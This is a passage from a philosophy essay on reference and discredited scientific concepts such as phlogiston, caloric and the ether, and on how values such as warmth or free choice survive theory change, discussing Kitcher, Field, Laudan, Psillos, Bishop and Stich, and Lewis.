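This account explains how Priestley could discover something important while using a defective vocabulary. It also fits how chemists behaved at the time. According to *Reference, natural kinds and elements* (2018), "dephlogisticated air" translated almost exactly into the other names for oxygen, although "dephlogisticated" had no counterpart in the vocabulary of Lavoisier's followers. A phrase can refer even if one of its parts describes the thing wrongly, as "shooting star" refers to a piece of rock.

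However, Priestley didn't know he had two intentions that could differ in what they referred to. He thought the gas in front of him *was* air without phlogiston, and on most occasions he probably meant both. Kitcher says the dominant intention determines what the word refers to, but critics doubt that we can tell which one was dominant, and neither may have been.

The uncertainty matters less for the value that Priestley attached to the gas. After breathing some, he reported that his chest felt light and easy for a while, and he guessed that the gas might one day become a fashionable luxury. He liked it for its effect on him, and accepting Lavoisier's theory, which he never did, would have given him no reason to like it less. If he had instead prized the gas for its purity, as air from which a taint had been removed, his value would have depended on that description and would have lost its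 object. Someone who asks whether "free choice" refers could likewise ask which uses of the phrase her wish to punish depends on. If she looks at the defendant and wants *him* to suffer for *that* choice, she is pointing at something real. But if she wants him to suffer because nothing earlier made him choose as he did, she may well be in the same position as Priestley when he spoke of air without phlogiston.

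### Newton's mass

Hartry Field argued in 1973 that a word can also refer partly to one thing and partly to another. For Newton, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same whoever measures it. In special relativity, the momentum of a body moving at speed v is

p = m₀v / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light and m₀ is the mass found by someone moving along with the body. No single quantity in this equation does everything that Newton expected of mass. *Rest mass*, m₀, is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity doesn't give the momentum. *Relativistic mass*, m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), gives the right momentum, but it depends on who is measuring. A one-kilogram body passing at 60 per cent of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. At the speed of the earth in its orbit, the two quantities differ by about five parts in a billion,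 so Newton had no occasion to distinguish them.

Field saw nothing in Newton's usage that made "mass" refer to rest mass rather than relativistic mass, or the reverse, so he said that it *partially* referred to both. On this view, a Newtonian statement is true if it comes out true whichever quantity we substitute, and false if it comes out false for both. "Mass is the same for every observer" is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass, so it is neither true nor false. If we add "and momentum is mass times velocity", the whole statement is false, because each quantity satisfies only half of it. John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that Newton's term refers determinately to rest mass.

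Field's rule is also useful for everyday words, including words for things people value. Suppose that "heat", before Black, partially referred to both temperature and internal energy. "The kettle has more heat in it now than before it boiled" is then true, because it is true of both. "The bath has more heat in it than the thimble" has no truth value if both are at 40 °C, because it is true of internal energy but false of temperature. Someone whose preferences about heat all concerned cases like the kettle, where the two quantities rise together, would never have had to decide which of them he valued.

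### Laudan's list

Larry Laudan used the history of science to challenge *scientific realism*, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true. Putnam had defended realism by arguing that the success of science would be a miracle if realism were false. Laudan answered with a list of twelve once-successful theories whose central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, referred to nothing. The list, which he said he could extend "ad nauseam", includes the phlogiston theory, the caloric theory, the theory of bodily humours and the theory of the *luminiferous ether*, the medium in which light waves were supposed to travel.

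Laudan's best example is the ether. The French physicist Augustin Fresnel's wave theory implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot in the middle, which seemed absurd but turned out to be true. Laudan adds that Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Theories about things that do exist have also failed badly. In the eighteenth century, the atomic theory did so poorly that most chemists gave it up, and geologists largely rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents for about thirty years. Laudan also assumes that a theory can't be approximately true unless its central terms refer. If that assumption and his list are both right, a theory's success isn't good evidence that it is approximately true.

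These cases also weaken a defence sometimes given for threatened values, such as the argument that there must be free will because praise, blame and promises work so well. Phlogiston theory also worked well, and chemists still abandoned it. According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, even Kitcher, who thinks they were right to do so, grants that at first neither phlogiston theory nor its rival clearly fitted the evidence better.

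Today's successor concepts may fail too. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, lists "gravitational force" with "phlogiston" and "luminiferous ether" as terms that appear to refer to nothing real. Until Einstein, gravitational force was about as secure as a scientific concept could be. A person who moves her values onto whatever physicists currently believe in may have to move them again.

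### Did caloric matter?

Psillos, in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, defends realism against Laudan, first by shortening Laudan's list. He counts a theory as successful only if it predicted something that wasn't used in constructing it and came from a science with an established body of background knowledge. The theory of humours fails this test. But Psillos concedes that the caloric and ether theories pass it, so he divides an old theory into the parts that produced its successes and the parts that didn't. A hypothesis helped produce a successful prediction if the prediction doesn't follow without it and no other reasonable hypothesis available could have replaced it. If later scientists kept the parts that produced the successes, realists can say that those parts were approximately true.

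The speed of sound is one of his examples. Newton had assumed in effect that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave squeezes it, which gives a speed of √(P/ρ), where P is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. At 0 °C that is about 280 metres per second, but the real speed is about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who believed in caloric, realised that squeezing warms the air and the vibrations are too quick for the heat to escape. The speed then becomes √(γP/ρ), where γ is the ratio of the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure to that needed at constant volume, about 1.4. This formula gives the right answer and does not depend on whether heat is a fluid or a motion. Psillos had argued in *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat* (1994) that the same is true of the laws for measuring quantities of heat and of Sadi Carnot's theory of engines.

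Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He argues that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes, so caloric remains a good example for Laudan. Thermal expansion seems to support him. Caloric theorists explained it by the repulsion between caloric particles, and without those particles the explanation is reduced to the fact that hot things expand. Votsis and Schurz reply that the explanation had the right structure. Adding heat increases an outward push, which increases the volume, and that remains true when moving molecules do the pushing.

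Psillos and Chang partly differ in what they count as a success. If a success is a correct number or law, Psillos has a strong case, because Laplace could have got his formula without the fluid. But if explaining *why* something happens also counts, much of the caloric theory's success depended on the fluid, and scientists have since abandoned those explanations. Chang adds that a belief may be false even if scientists have kept it through several changes of theory.

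Hindsight is also a danger, since we can easily conclude that the parts of a theory we kept were the parts that mattered. Stanford (2003) thinks realists who reply to Laudan in this way win only Pyrrhic victories. Psillos answers that scientists made this distinction themselves at the time, and that the leading supporters of the caloric theory never committed themselves to a material fluid. Lavoisier's remark in his textbook supports this, as does a memoir of the 1780s in which he and Laplace declined to decide whether heat was a fluid or motion. But Lavoisier also described combined caloric as part of the substance of bodies, which sounds as if he believed in the fluid. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical accuracy are good enough to settle what Black and Lavoisier thought about this, so the dispute can be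 resolved.

Psillos makes a bolder claim about the ether. He thinks that "luminiferous ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, and he supports this with a *causal-descriptive* theory of reference. Roughly, a term refers to whatever causes the events that scientists introduced it to explain, provided that it has the core properties by which it was supposed to cause them. Physicists introduced the ether as something that carries light waves and stores their energy between the lamp and the eye, and the field does both. Oxygen, by contrast, isn't phlogiston, because a burning body doesn't give it off. The theory can also handle the neutrino, since Pauli specified both an effect and the kind of thing that was supposed to produce it. It even gives the sensible result that "witch" never referred to the friendless old women, because they didn't have the powers by which witches were supposed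 to kill cattle.

The causal-descriptive theory is probably the best of the accounts, but it relies on a distinction between core properties and the rest, and for the ether that distinction is disputable. Many nineteenth-century physicists took the ether to be a mechanical substance through which the earth moves. If that belief belongs to the core, there is no ether, which is what most physicists have said since Einstein. Similarly, whether free choices exist would depend on whether independence from earlier causes is one of their core properties, and the citizen and the wedding registrar would disagree about that. So the theory still needs an answer to Joyce's question about which beliefs are non-negotiable.

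Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, suspects that philosophers have been misled by accidents of vocabulary. Scientists sometimes keep a word through a radical change of theory and sometimes drop one although much of the theory continues. He asks readers to imagine what we would say now if physicists had kept "caloric" and "ether". In 1911 the physicist Hugh Callendar proposed that Carnot's caloric was what we call entropy. Carnot had thought that caloric passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes through a mill. Heat doesn't, because some of it becomes work. But in an ideal engine, the heat taken in divided by the temperature of the boiler equals the heat given out divided by the temperature of the condenser, so this ratio does pass through undiminished. If Callendar's proposal had caught on, textbooks might now say that caloric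 is real and that Lavoisier was mistaken about its nature, much as they say that atoms are real and that Dalton was wrong to think them indivisible. A warmth-lover brought up on Lavoisier would then never have despaired at being told that caloric doesn't exist, even though nothing about his warm bath would have been different.

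## Whether reference decides if a concept survives

Bishop and Stich think that even the right theory of reference couldn't settle whether caloric, witches or free choices exist. They call the attempt to settle such questions this way "the flight to reference" and argue that everyone who has tried it has left out a step.

### The missing step

Their main example is the dispute between Lycan and the eliminativists. An eliminativist infers from the description theory that "belief" refers to nothing, and concludes that there are no beliefs. Lycan infers from the causal theory that the word refers to some inner state, and therefore that there are beliefs.

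The last inference in each argument goes from a claim about a word to a claim about what exists. It relies on a principle:

x is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to x

Bishop and Stich accept this principle, along with similar ones for "pig" and every other such word. A relation between words and things that didn't satisfy it wouldn't be reference. The eliminativist and Lycan describe different relations, and each says that his is reference. Each therefore ought to show that his relation satisfies the principle, but neither has shown this. Since the two relations pick out different things, at most one of them can satisfy it.

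Checking examples wouldn't help much. Both relations connect "pig" with pigs. They differ over words like "belief" and "phlogiston", but to find out which relation obeys the principle for those words, one would already have to know whether beliefs and phlogiston exist.

A theorist might answer that the principle isn't part of what "reference" means, so he may use the word for whatever relation he likes. Bishop and Stich reply that he then has to show separately that the principle is true of his relation. If the principle is part of the meaning, he has to show that his relation deserves to be called "reference". As far as they know, nobody has tried to do either.

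They find the same gap in Kitcher's defence of Priestley. Kitcher claims that "dephlogisticated air" sometimes referred to oxygen. To conclude that some of Priestley's remarks about dephlogisticated air were true, he needs a second principle, that a remark of the form "a is F" is true if and only if "a" refers to something of which "F" is true. Someone who thought the phrase always referred by description could use the same principle to conclude that the remarks weren't true.

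Kitcher suggested to Bishop and Stich that scientists often argue this way. Astronomers inferred from the orbit of Uranus that there was another planet, and from that they inferred how bright it would look. Bishop and Stich answer that the astronomers could rely at both steps on Newtonian physics, which was extraordinarily well confirmed. No theory of reference is nearly as well confirmed.

*Deflationists* about reference can avoid the problem, because they think there is nothing more to reference than principles like the one about "belief". But they can't use reference to find out whether beliefs exist. To find out whether "belief" refers to a certain brain state, they would have to ask whether that state is a belief, which was the original question.

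Bishop and Stich therefore leave open whether beliefs exist. Their argument does not affect an eliminativist who argues directly about beliefs, without mentioning the word "belief".

### Jackson and Devitt

Stich had once been an eliminativist. According to Papineau, Stich and two colleagues argued in 1990 that there are no beliefs if nothing in the brain has the right internal causal structure. In a 1991 paper, Stich concluded that there is no determinate answer to whether beliefs would exist in that case, because intuitions about language can't decide what "belief" refers to. He added that the relation those intuitions pick out isn't especially important.

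Frank Jackson persuaded Stich that this conclusion would apply beyond beliefs. If the existence of beliefs depends on which theory of reference is correct, so does the existence of Venus, and if no single theory is correct, there is no single answer about Venus either. Stich avoided this result by denying that such questions depend on a theory of reference. In *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, Jackson (2009) accepts that they do and looks for the right theory.

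In *Replies to Critics*, Stich sets out Jackson's view and answers it. Jackson allows that several relations may deserve the name "reference", but he thinks one of them is the right one for questions about what exists. He sees language as a code. People first have thoughts that represent things as being a certain way, and they implicitly agree that certain sounds and marks will make those thoughts public. The right relation is the one that lets the sounds and marks do this.

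Stich replies that he can go through the eliminativist's argument silently, supposing that everyday psychology is badly mistaken and wondering whether to conclude that there are no beliefs or that beliefs are unlike what people thought. Jackson's theory explains how public words get their reference from thoughts, but not what Stich's thought about beliefs refers to, which he needs to know to answer his question. The objection doesn't show that Jackson's account is wrong, but it does show that the account lacks the part needed to settle the dispute.

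Michael Devitt is a leading defender of the causal theory, but he agrees with Stich that reference is the wrong place to start. In a chapter about whether words and thoughts have meanings, Devitt (1995), in *Eliminativism and Revisionism*, says that every argument for eliminating something has this form:

1. If anything were an F, it would be G.
2. Nothing is G.

It follows that there are no Fs. Neither premise is about words. A realist can reply that Fs aren't essentially G, and Devitt concedes that this disagreement may be hard to settle. He himself thinks that meanings exist and are, with minor revisions, the properties people already ascribe to thoughts and utterances, so he sees no need to eliminate them or replace them with very different properties.

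Joyce's argument against morality fits Devitt's form, with inescapable reasons as G. So does the citizen's argument that a free choice would have to be independent of earlier causes. Anyone who accepts Devitt's advice therefore still has to ask which beliefs are non-negotiable, but can do so without going through semantics first.

Devitt recommends settling what Fs are by starting with examples that seem uncontroversial and investigating what they have in common. The investigation may overturn some of the examples, as when people learned that whales aren't fish. This method works well for warmth, because everyone can agree that hot baths and fires are warm before anyone has a theory of warmth. It works less well for witches, because someone who denies that witches exist won't accept anyone as an uncontroversial example.

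Devitt (2009), in *On determining what there isn't*, compares his answers with Stich's. He would study reference by starting with clear cases, such as the relation between "cat" and cats. Stich objects that the clear cases might turn out to involve two different relations, just as jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. This caused no trouble for jade, since a laboratory can test a doubtful stone and call it jade if it is either mineral. But "phlogiston" is causally linked to oxygen, while nothing fits its description. If some words refer through causal links and others through descriptions, we can't tell from the clear cases which kind of word "phlogiston" is.

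### Gödel and Schmidt

*Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) argues that these arguments would fail even if somebody supplied Bishop and Stich's missing step. It challenges the evidence for theories of reference, which consists largely of philosophers' intuitions about examples.

Saul Kripke provided the most influential examples. He observed that biblical scholars generally think Jonah existed, although they assume that the story about him is substantially false. Devitt and Porot (2018) point out in *The Reference of Proper Names* that, on the description theory, a false story would mean that there was no Jonah. In another example, a man called Schmidt proves the theorem for which Kurt Gödel is famous, and Gödel gets hold of the manuscript and takes the credit. Kripke thought it obvious that someone who has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem would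 still be talking about Gödel when using his name, although Schmidt fits the description.

Mallon and colleagues gave versions of the Gödel story to American students and to Chinese students in Hong Kong, all fluent in English. They ran two studies with four stories. Most of the Americans agreed with Kripke about each story, while most of the Chinese students thought the speaker was talking about the man who had really done the work. But the differences within each group were also large. On one story, 45 per cent of the Americans disagreed with Kripke, and on some stories over 30 per cent of the Chinese students agreed with him.

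A philosopher could respond by giving up the search for a theory of reference, but then he would have no theory to argue from. He could choose a theory because he likes its conclusions, but then he couldn't use it to support them. Or he could say that a word refers differently for people with different intuitions. "Beliefs exist" might then be true when Lycan says it, and "Beliefs do not exist" true when an eliminativist says it. The two would not contradict each other, just as a man in New York who says that it is noon does not contradict a woman in Paris who says that it isn't.

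Mallon and colleagues find this last response absurd. The man in New York knows where he is, but people don't know which group they belong to. To find out, somebody would have to question every speaker about many cases. Even a philosopher's stated theory is a poor guide to his intuitions, since almost all philosophers accepted the description theory until many of them realized from Kripke's examples that they didn't agree with it. So nobody could tell whether two people who seemed to disagree really did.

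They extend this worry to "discourse about anything at all", which goes too far. The two theories give the same answer when the thing that fits the description is also the thing at the end of the causal chain, as it nearly always is. People who disagree about whether the cat is in the kitchen needn't worry about their intuitions about reference. The worry is serious for words like "witch" and "phlogiston", where the description and the causal chain don't pick out the same thing.

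Critics have also questioned whether the experiments matter as much as Mallon and colleagues think. Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson (2010), in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, argue that the Gödel story doesn't decide between the theories, and that doing so requires quite different data. Kripke had other arguments, for example that people can refer to Richard Feynman even if they know only that he was a physicist, a description that fits many people. Andow, in *Intuitions, Disagreement and Referential Pluralism*, argues that philosophers can keep using intuitions that vary without concluding that reference varies too. The experiments do show, though, that "everyone would say so" is weak support for a theory of reference, since nearly half the people asked said something else.

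### The catoblepas

Those experiments were about names, whereas "warmth" and "free choice" are words for kinds of thing. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, argue that a word for a natural kind can refer causally in one conversation and by description in another. Their best-known example is the catoblepas, which medieval writers described as a bull-like beast with a head so heavy that it always hung down and a gaze that killed. Nothing fits this description, but participants learned that the description came from encounters with wildebeest. They tended to reject the sentence "Catoblepas exist" and to accept "Catoblepas are wildebeest".

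If both answers are literally correct, the word must change its reference between the two sentences, since wildebeest exist. But people may have understood the second sentence loosely. Somebody who says that the Loch Ness monster is a floating log means that people mistook a log for a monster, not that the monster exists. "Catoblepas are wildebeest" could mean something similar, in which case the word needn't have two meanings.

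Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, object to experiments that use unfamiliar words and fantastical stories. People have no settled use for "catoblepas", so they may be inventing one during the experiment. Devitt and Porter tested theories of reference against how people use biological terms. Their participants contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves. Either an ambiguous word or a puzzling story could produce such contradictions.

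Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested a familiar word, "water", with Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, where a liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst but has a completely different chemical composition. Philosophers have usually said that this liquid isn't water. In four experiments, ordinary people tended to say that it is water in one sense but not in another. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people have two sets of criteria for natural kinds, one concerning how a thing looks and behaves and the other its deeper causes. That may be right, but people will also agree that a wooden decoy is in some sense a duck, and few would conclude that "duck" has a second meaning that covers decoys.

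In two experiments reported in 2012, James Genone and Tania Lombrozo varied whether a speaker had correct information about a kind and whether she had the right causal connection to it. Both factors affected people's judgements about what her concept referred to. The same individuals took account of both, so the results didn't come from some people caring only about descriptions and others only about causes. Genone and Lombrozo found no reliable difference between natural kinds and kinds that people define by convention.

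In Devitt and Porter's terminology, Genone and Lombrozo's results suggest a *hybrid* theory, on which a word has one meaning that depends partly on descriptions and partly on causes. Nichols and colleagues defend an *ambiguity* theory, on which a word has two meanings. The difference matters to someone deciding what to say about a discredited concept, because they can choose between two established meanings only if the word is ambiguous. If the word is hybrid, its single meaning may give a clear answer or leave the matter vague in a case like the catoblepas. The experiments don't yet decide between the two theories, and none of them tested a word for something the participants cared about.

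### Choosing what to say

In *Free Will Eliminativism*, Caruso (2015) explains a practical lesson that Shaun Nichols draws from the ambiguity theory, then criticises how Nichols applies it to free will. People once thought that whales were fish. When taxonomists discovered the mistake, they kept the word and reclassified whales as mammals, though they could have said that whales had never existed. People did draw that kind of conclusion about witches and phlogiston. Nichols thinks that "there are no Fs" and "Fs aren't what we thought" can both be correct, because each relies on a different way of fixing reference. If so, we have some freedom to decide which to say, and practical reasons can guide us.

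Such reasons matter in the case of race. Mallon and colleagues describe sceptics who say races don't exist because nothing fits what people ordinarily believe about race. Robin Andreasen answers them with the causal theory. The two sides could agree about all the genetics and still have practical reasons for preferring different words. A hospital that stopped recording race might not notice that it was treating some patients worse than others. But a school that taught children to sort people by race might encourage them to believe in inherited differences of character that don't exist.

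A modest form of Nichols's proposal survives Bishop and Stich's objection. Someone who notices that speakers accept both sentences about the catoblepas can choose between them without a theory of reference, because she isn't using the word to learn about animals. She already knows that there are wildebeest and that no animal kills people by looking at them.

A speaker can choose how to fix a word's reference, but the choice has limits. She may say that catoblepas exist, but she may not then warn travellers about their supposedly deadly gaze. Nor can she choose a meaning that other speakers don't recognise. Someone who decides to call oxygen "phlogiston" and then announces that phlogiston exists has only started using the word in a new way. Sometimes there is no choice to make, because both ways of fixing reference give the same answer, as Caruso argues they do for free will.

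Pinder (2016), in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism*, suggests a more disciplined way to choose. He borrows Rudolf Carnap's *explication*, in which a theorist deliberately replaces a vague concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be precise, resemble the old one in the ways that matter, and help to solve problems. Astronomers did this in 2006 for "planet", which until then had nine standard examples but no agreed definition. Under the new definition, which eight of the nine meet, a planet orbits a star, is large enough for gravity to have made it round but too small for fusion, and has cleared its orbit of debris.

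Pinder thinks Paul Churchland's argument against beliefs can start from an explication. Churchland could recommend defining "belief" by the laws of everyday psychology because that definition is precise and helps to explain behaviour, whatever ordinary speakers' intuitions are. But a defender of beliefs can offer a rival definition under which beliefs could exist even if those laws are wrong. Pinder's criteria might favour one definition over the other for a given scientific purpose. He also reports a warning that precision can be risky, since a more exact description is more likely to fit nothing. Someone could make any concept empty by defining it strictly enough.

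A person who wants to protect a value has a special reason for caution. The citizen who wants wrongdoers to suffer has a motive to say that free choices exist but are not quite what she had imagined. Usage may well permit her to say this, but if she then argues that wrongdoers deserve to suffer *because* they chose freely, she is relying on a claim she picked because it helps that argument. She can check her argument by describing a case without the word "free". The man hit his neighbour, nobody threatened him, he understood what he was doing, and causes from before his birth led him to do it. She needs to explain why he should suffer for that, and choosing to call his action "free" doesn't give her a reason she didn't already have.

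### What a word is about and what to care about

Suppose philosophers agreed on a theory of reference, supplied the missing step and proved that "warmth" had always referred to molecular motion. To conclude that he should value molecular motion, the warmth-lover would still need the principle that someone who values a thing under one name should value it under every name.

People's wishes don't obey that principle. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he didn't want to marry his mother. When he learned the truth, he knew whom the name "Jocasta" referred to, and he was horrified. Yudkowsky could say that his default allows for this, because Oedipus had a separate reason to change his mind. That is fair, since Oedipus already had strong feelings about marrying his mother, and hardly anyone has feelings about molecular motion before learning that it is heat. But Oedipus's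 reason came from other things he cared about, and a theory of reference couldn't have supplied it.

A value can disappear even when the new information is much less shocking. A woman treasures a ring because she thinks her grandmother wore it, then learns that her grandfather bought it after the funeral. "This ring" still refers to the same piece of gold. She may reasonably stop treasuring it, or find that she has grown fond of it for itself. Conversely, a man may put out crumbs every winter for a robin that he thinks has visited him for fifteen years. Robins rarely live that long, so he has almost certainly been feeding several birds. No single bird is the one he had in mind, but he may happily keep putting out crumbs.

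It would also be odd if values followed words when words change their reference. Koch and Wiegmann ran two experiments with variants of the Twin Earth story, in which speakers keep applying a word such as "water" or "salt" to a different substance. Participants' answers indicated that the word eventually comes to refer to the new substance, which Koch and Wiegmann take as evidence against Kripke's version of the causal theory. Suppose a cook who loves salt moves to a place where people use the word for some other white crystal. After enough years there, her word "salt" may refer to that crystal, but she would hardly have come to love it just because her neighbours call it "salt".

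Stich's reply to Jackson also applies here. An infant likes being warm before she has any words, so a theory about public language can't establish what her liking is about. A theory of what feelings and thoughts refer to might show that her liking was directed at molecular motion all along, but once she was old enough, she could still ask whether she wanted to keep the liking.

Reference does guide some values. A man who loves his brother goes on loving him after discovering that he was wrong about his brother's job, politics and past, because he loves that person and not whoever fits a description. If the warmth-lover cares about warmth in this way, he can learn what he loves by finding out what "warmth" refers to. But he can't learn from a theory of language that he cares in this way. The citizen is in the same position with free choice. If philosophers proved that the phrase refers to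 whatever happens when an ordinary bridegroom decides to marry, she would know that free choices exist and have earlier causes, but she would still have to decide whether a man who made one deserves to suffer for it.

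## How the nearest successor is judged

Someone who sets words aside and asks only what he cares about must still decide which of the things a new theory offers comes nearest to his old concept, and whether it comes near enough. David Lewis developed the most exact method for making this comparison, building on work by Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap.

### From a theory to a definition

The method makes the description theory of reference exact. Write down everything believed of F that helps to define it, and call the result T(F). Then replace "F" with a variable wherever it occurs, which leaves an open sentence, T(x). The definition is

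F = the one and only x such that T(x)

If exactly one thing satisfies T(x), F names that thing. Otherwise F names nothing.

Papineau uses atoms as an example. Suppose we define atoms as the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, which come in a different kind for each element and combine in simple whole-number ratios. Then "there are atoms" means that something has all three features. Chemists had to discover that something does, and they could have discovered that nothing does. The definition guarantees only that if one kind of thing has these features, it is atoms.

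The method also explains how people can deny that something exists without changing what the word for it means. A modern chemist who says there is no phlogiston can mean exactly what Stahl meant by the word, because she can accept his definition without believing that anything satisfies it.

Concepts are often defined together. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) imagines a detective who attributes a series of murders to a couple he calls Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher. His theory covers what each did and how they are related. To define the two names, we replace both with variables and look for the one pair of people who fit the theory. The citizen's concepts of free choice, guilt and desert may be connected in a similar way. If so, she can't lose just one of them under the strict method, because all the definitions fail when nothing fits the whole pattern.

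Some of the words in the theory must already have a meaning, or there would be nothing to tie the pattern to the world. With that in place, we can apply the method to heat. Suppose that people believe four things about it:

- (a) It causes felt warmth.
- (b) It flows from hot bodies to cold ones.
- (c) It melts ice.
- (d) It is a conserved substance.

Molecular motion meets the first three conditions, if we count the passing of energy from faster molecules to slower ones as a flow. It fails the fourth, because motion isn't a substance and rubbing two things together produces more of it. Electric charge is conserved, so it meets the fourth condition if we count it as a substance, but it meets none of the others. Since nothing meets all four, the strict method implies that "heat" names nothing and that the warmth-lover was right to despair.

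### Near enough, and nearer than any rival

Lewis made the method less strict. He thought Jack the Ripper might be the person who comes closest to having done what the detective describes. Such a person is an *imperfect realizer*, something that fits most but not all of the description.

An imperfect realizer has to come near enough to the description and nearer than any rival. Without the first condition, the nearest candidate would get the name however distant it was. If all the deaths attributed to Jack the Ripper had been accidents, some Londoner would still have come closest to fitting the description, perhaps by leaving a cellar door open, but that person would not be Jack the Ripper. The second condition prevents a word from having two referents.

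In a 1972 paper, Lewis suggested that a candidate should satisfy most of the beliefs. Molecular motion satisfies three of the four, so it passes. But we could equally well divide (d) into five beliefs: that heat is a fluid, it is weightless, its particles repel one another, nothing creates it, and nothing destroys it. Molecular motion then satisfies only three of the eight and fails, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

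Papineau notes that counting beliefs is a familiar difficulty, and objects that Lewis's rule gives them all equal importance. He suggests giving each candidate a score to which the more important beliefs contribute more. If the weights add up to 1, the score is simply the total weight of the beliefs that the candidate satisfies. Two sets of weights give very different results for heat:

| Weights | Molecular motion | Electric charge |
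|---|---|---|
| (a) 0.3, (b) 0.3, (c) 0.2, (d) 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (d) 0.6, the others sharing 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose the pass mark is 0.7. With the first set of weights, molecular motion passes and the warmth-lover can rescue his value. With the second set, neither candidate passes, so there is no heat and nothing to move the value onto. Electric charge comes nearest, and "heat" would name it if we lowered the pass mark to 0.6. The warmth-lover would then have to become fond of electricity, the silly result that Yudkowsky introduced rewinding to prevent.

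The result depends on w, the weight of (d). Molecular motion scores 1 − w and electric charge scores w. With a pass mark of 0.7, molecular motion is heat if w is 0.3 or less, electric charge is heat if w is 0.7 or more, and heat does not exist if w is in between. No experiment on gases can measure w, so two physicists could agree about every molecule and still disagree about whether heat exists.

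The arithmetic also makes Joyce's idea of a non-negotiable commitment precise. When the pass mark is 0.7, any belief that weighs more than 0.3 is non-negotiable, because a candidate that doesn't satisfy it scores below 0.7 even if it satisfies all the others. In the first set of weights, no single belief weighs that much. But (a) and (c) together weigh 0.5, so a candidate that satisfies neither can't pass. Joyce allowed that the claims about phlogiston might work this way.

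Scoring also requires deciding how to treat near misses. Molecular motion partly satisfies (d). When hot water mixes with cold in an insulated tub, the cold water gains as much energy as the hot water loses, as if a fixed quantity of something had moved from one to the other. If we give molecular motion half marks for (d), its score with the second set of weights rises from 0.4 to 0.7, which is enough to pass. Someone determined to rescue a value can often find a near miss that could be given partial credit.

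Some values don't suit a method that adds up scores for separate features. Suppose a woman wants her friends to be actually happy. An illusion of happy friends has many of the features she wants, so it might score fairly high, but she may think it worth nothing. She can deal with this by making reality a requirement, but she would then be using the weights to record a judgement she had already made.

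### When vagueness does no harm

Hardly anyone could say whether the conservation of heat weighs 0.2 or 0.3 in the concept. Papineau argues that this usually doesn't matter. In his simplest model, the beliefs about F fall into three groups. Some definitely help to define F, some possibly do, and the rest definitely don't. The vagueness is harmless if two conditions hold:

1. Only one thing satisfies all the definite beliefs.
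2. That thing also satisfies all the possible ones.

If only one candidate satisfies all the beliefs that definitely belong to the definition of F, and it also satisfies all those that possibly belong, then F refers to that candidate however we make the definition precise. The definite beliefs rule out every other candidate, and any possible beliefs we add are ones this candidate satisfies. For example, we needn't decide whether having a nucleus is part of the definition of an atom, since everything that meets the three chemical conditions has a nucleus.

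The same is true of weights. If people's use of "heat" narrows the weight of (d) to between 0.1 and 0.25, molecular motion scores at least 0.75 and passes with any weight in that range. If it narrows the weight only to between 0.2 and 0.6, molecular motion passes with some weights in the range and fails with others.

Geometry has a good example of harmful vagueness. People believed that a straight line was the shortest path between two points, and also that straight lines obey Euclid's axioms. They never had to ask whether the second belief was part of the definition, because they thought that every shortest path obeyed the axioms. Einstein's theory implies that in physical space shortest paths generally don't. We can say either that there are no straight lines in physical space or that there are some and they aren't Euclidean, and Papineau thinks that nothing in earlier usage makes one of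 these correct. He calls for a new decision about how to use the word. (Vagueness also does harm when several things satisfy the definite beliefs, which raises separate problems.)

Papineau gives several more examples of the same kind, including whether there are witches if nobody has magic powers. The witch example is surprising, because most people would say that magic powers are definitely part of the concept of a witch. To find out how people classify such a belief, Papineau would ask them what they would say if it turned out to be false. The belief is definite if they would say that there were no Fs, and only possible if they would be unsure. As noted above, people may not be able to predict how they would react to a discovery. But Papineau wants only a rough classification, and he expects people to be unsure in some cases.

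His model fits free choice well. The citizen and the wedding registrar would both say that someone who chooses freely acts without threats and understands what he is doing. The citizen would also make independence from earlier causes part of the definition, the registrar would not, and many other people probably have no settled opinion. Whether a vague concept like this causes trouble depends on the world as well as on the concept. If human choices were independent of earlier causes, all these people would be referring to the same choices and might never discover that their definitions differed.

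Papineau doubts that there is usually any objective reason to decide one way rather than another when a decision is needed. He compares "electricity" with "caloric". Scientists used both words for fluids that they thought flowed between bodies. They found that neither fluid exists, yet they kept "electricity" and dropped "caloric". He suspects that the difference lay in the scientists' ambitions. Scientists keep a tradition's words if they want to be seen as continuing it, and announce that its objects don't exist if they want to be seen as overthrowing it.

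Papineau isn't troubled by this, because such scientists decide only how to use a word once they have the evidence. That is reassuring about science, but a choice of words can't give the citizen a reason to punish anyone.

### Preferring natural kinds

Lewis thought that something outside human usage also helps determine what words refer to. He was answering Hilary Putnam, who had argued that a theory can't be false if it passes every test we could give it. Putnam reasoned that if our words refer to whatever makes the theory true, and we can assign things to words as we like, almost any world will contain things that make it true.

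Lewis replied that we are not free to do so, because some things are more *eligible* to be referents than others. The most eligible are those whose boundaries follow real similarities in nature. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, and both are more eligible than the class of green things. An object made up of the coffee in Lewis's cup, a nearby sparrow, his left shoe and the ink in one of his sentences is far less eligible than any of these. We can refer to it, as Lewis did by describing it, but a word will not refer to such a thing without good reason. Eligibility is weighed against fit with our beliefs, so a natural candidate can beat a *gerrymandered* one, an artificial collection like this, even if the natural one fits a little less well.

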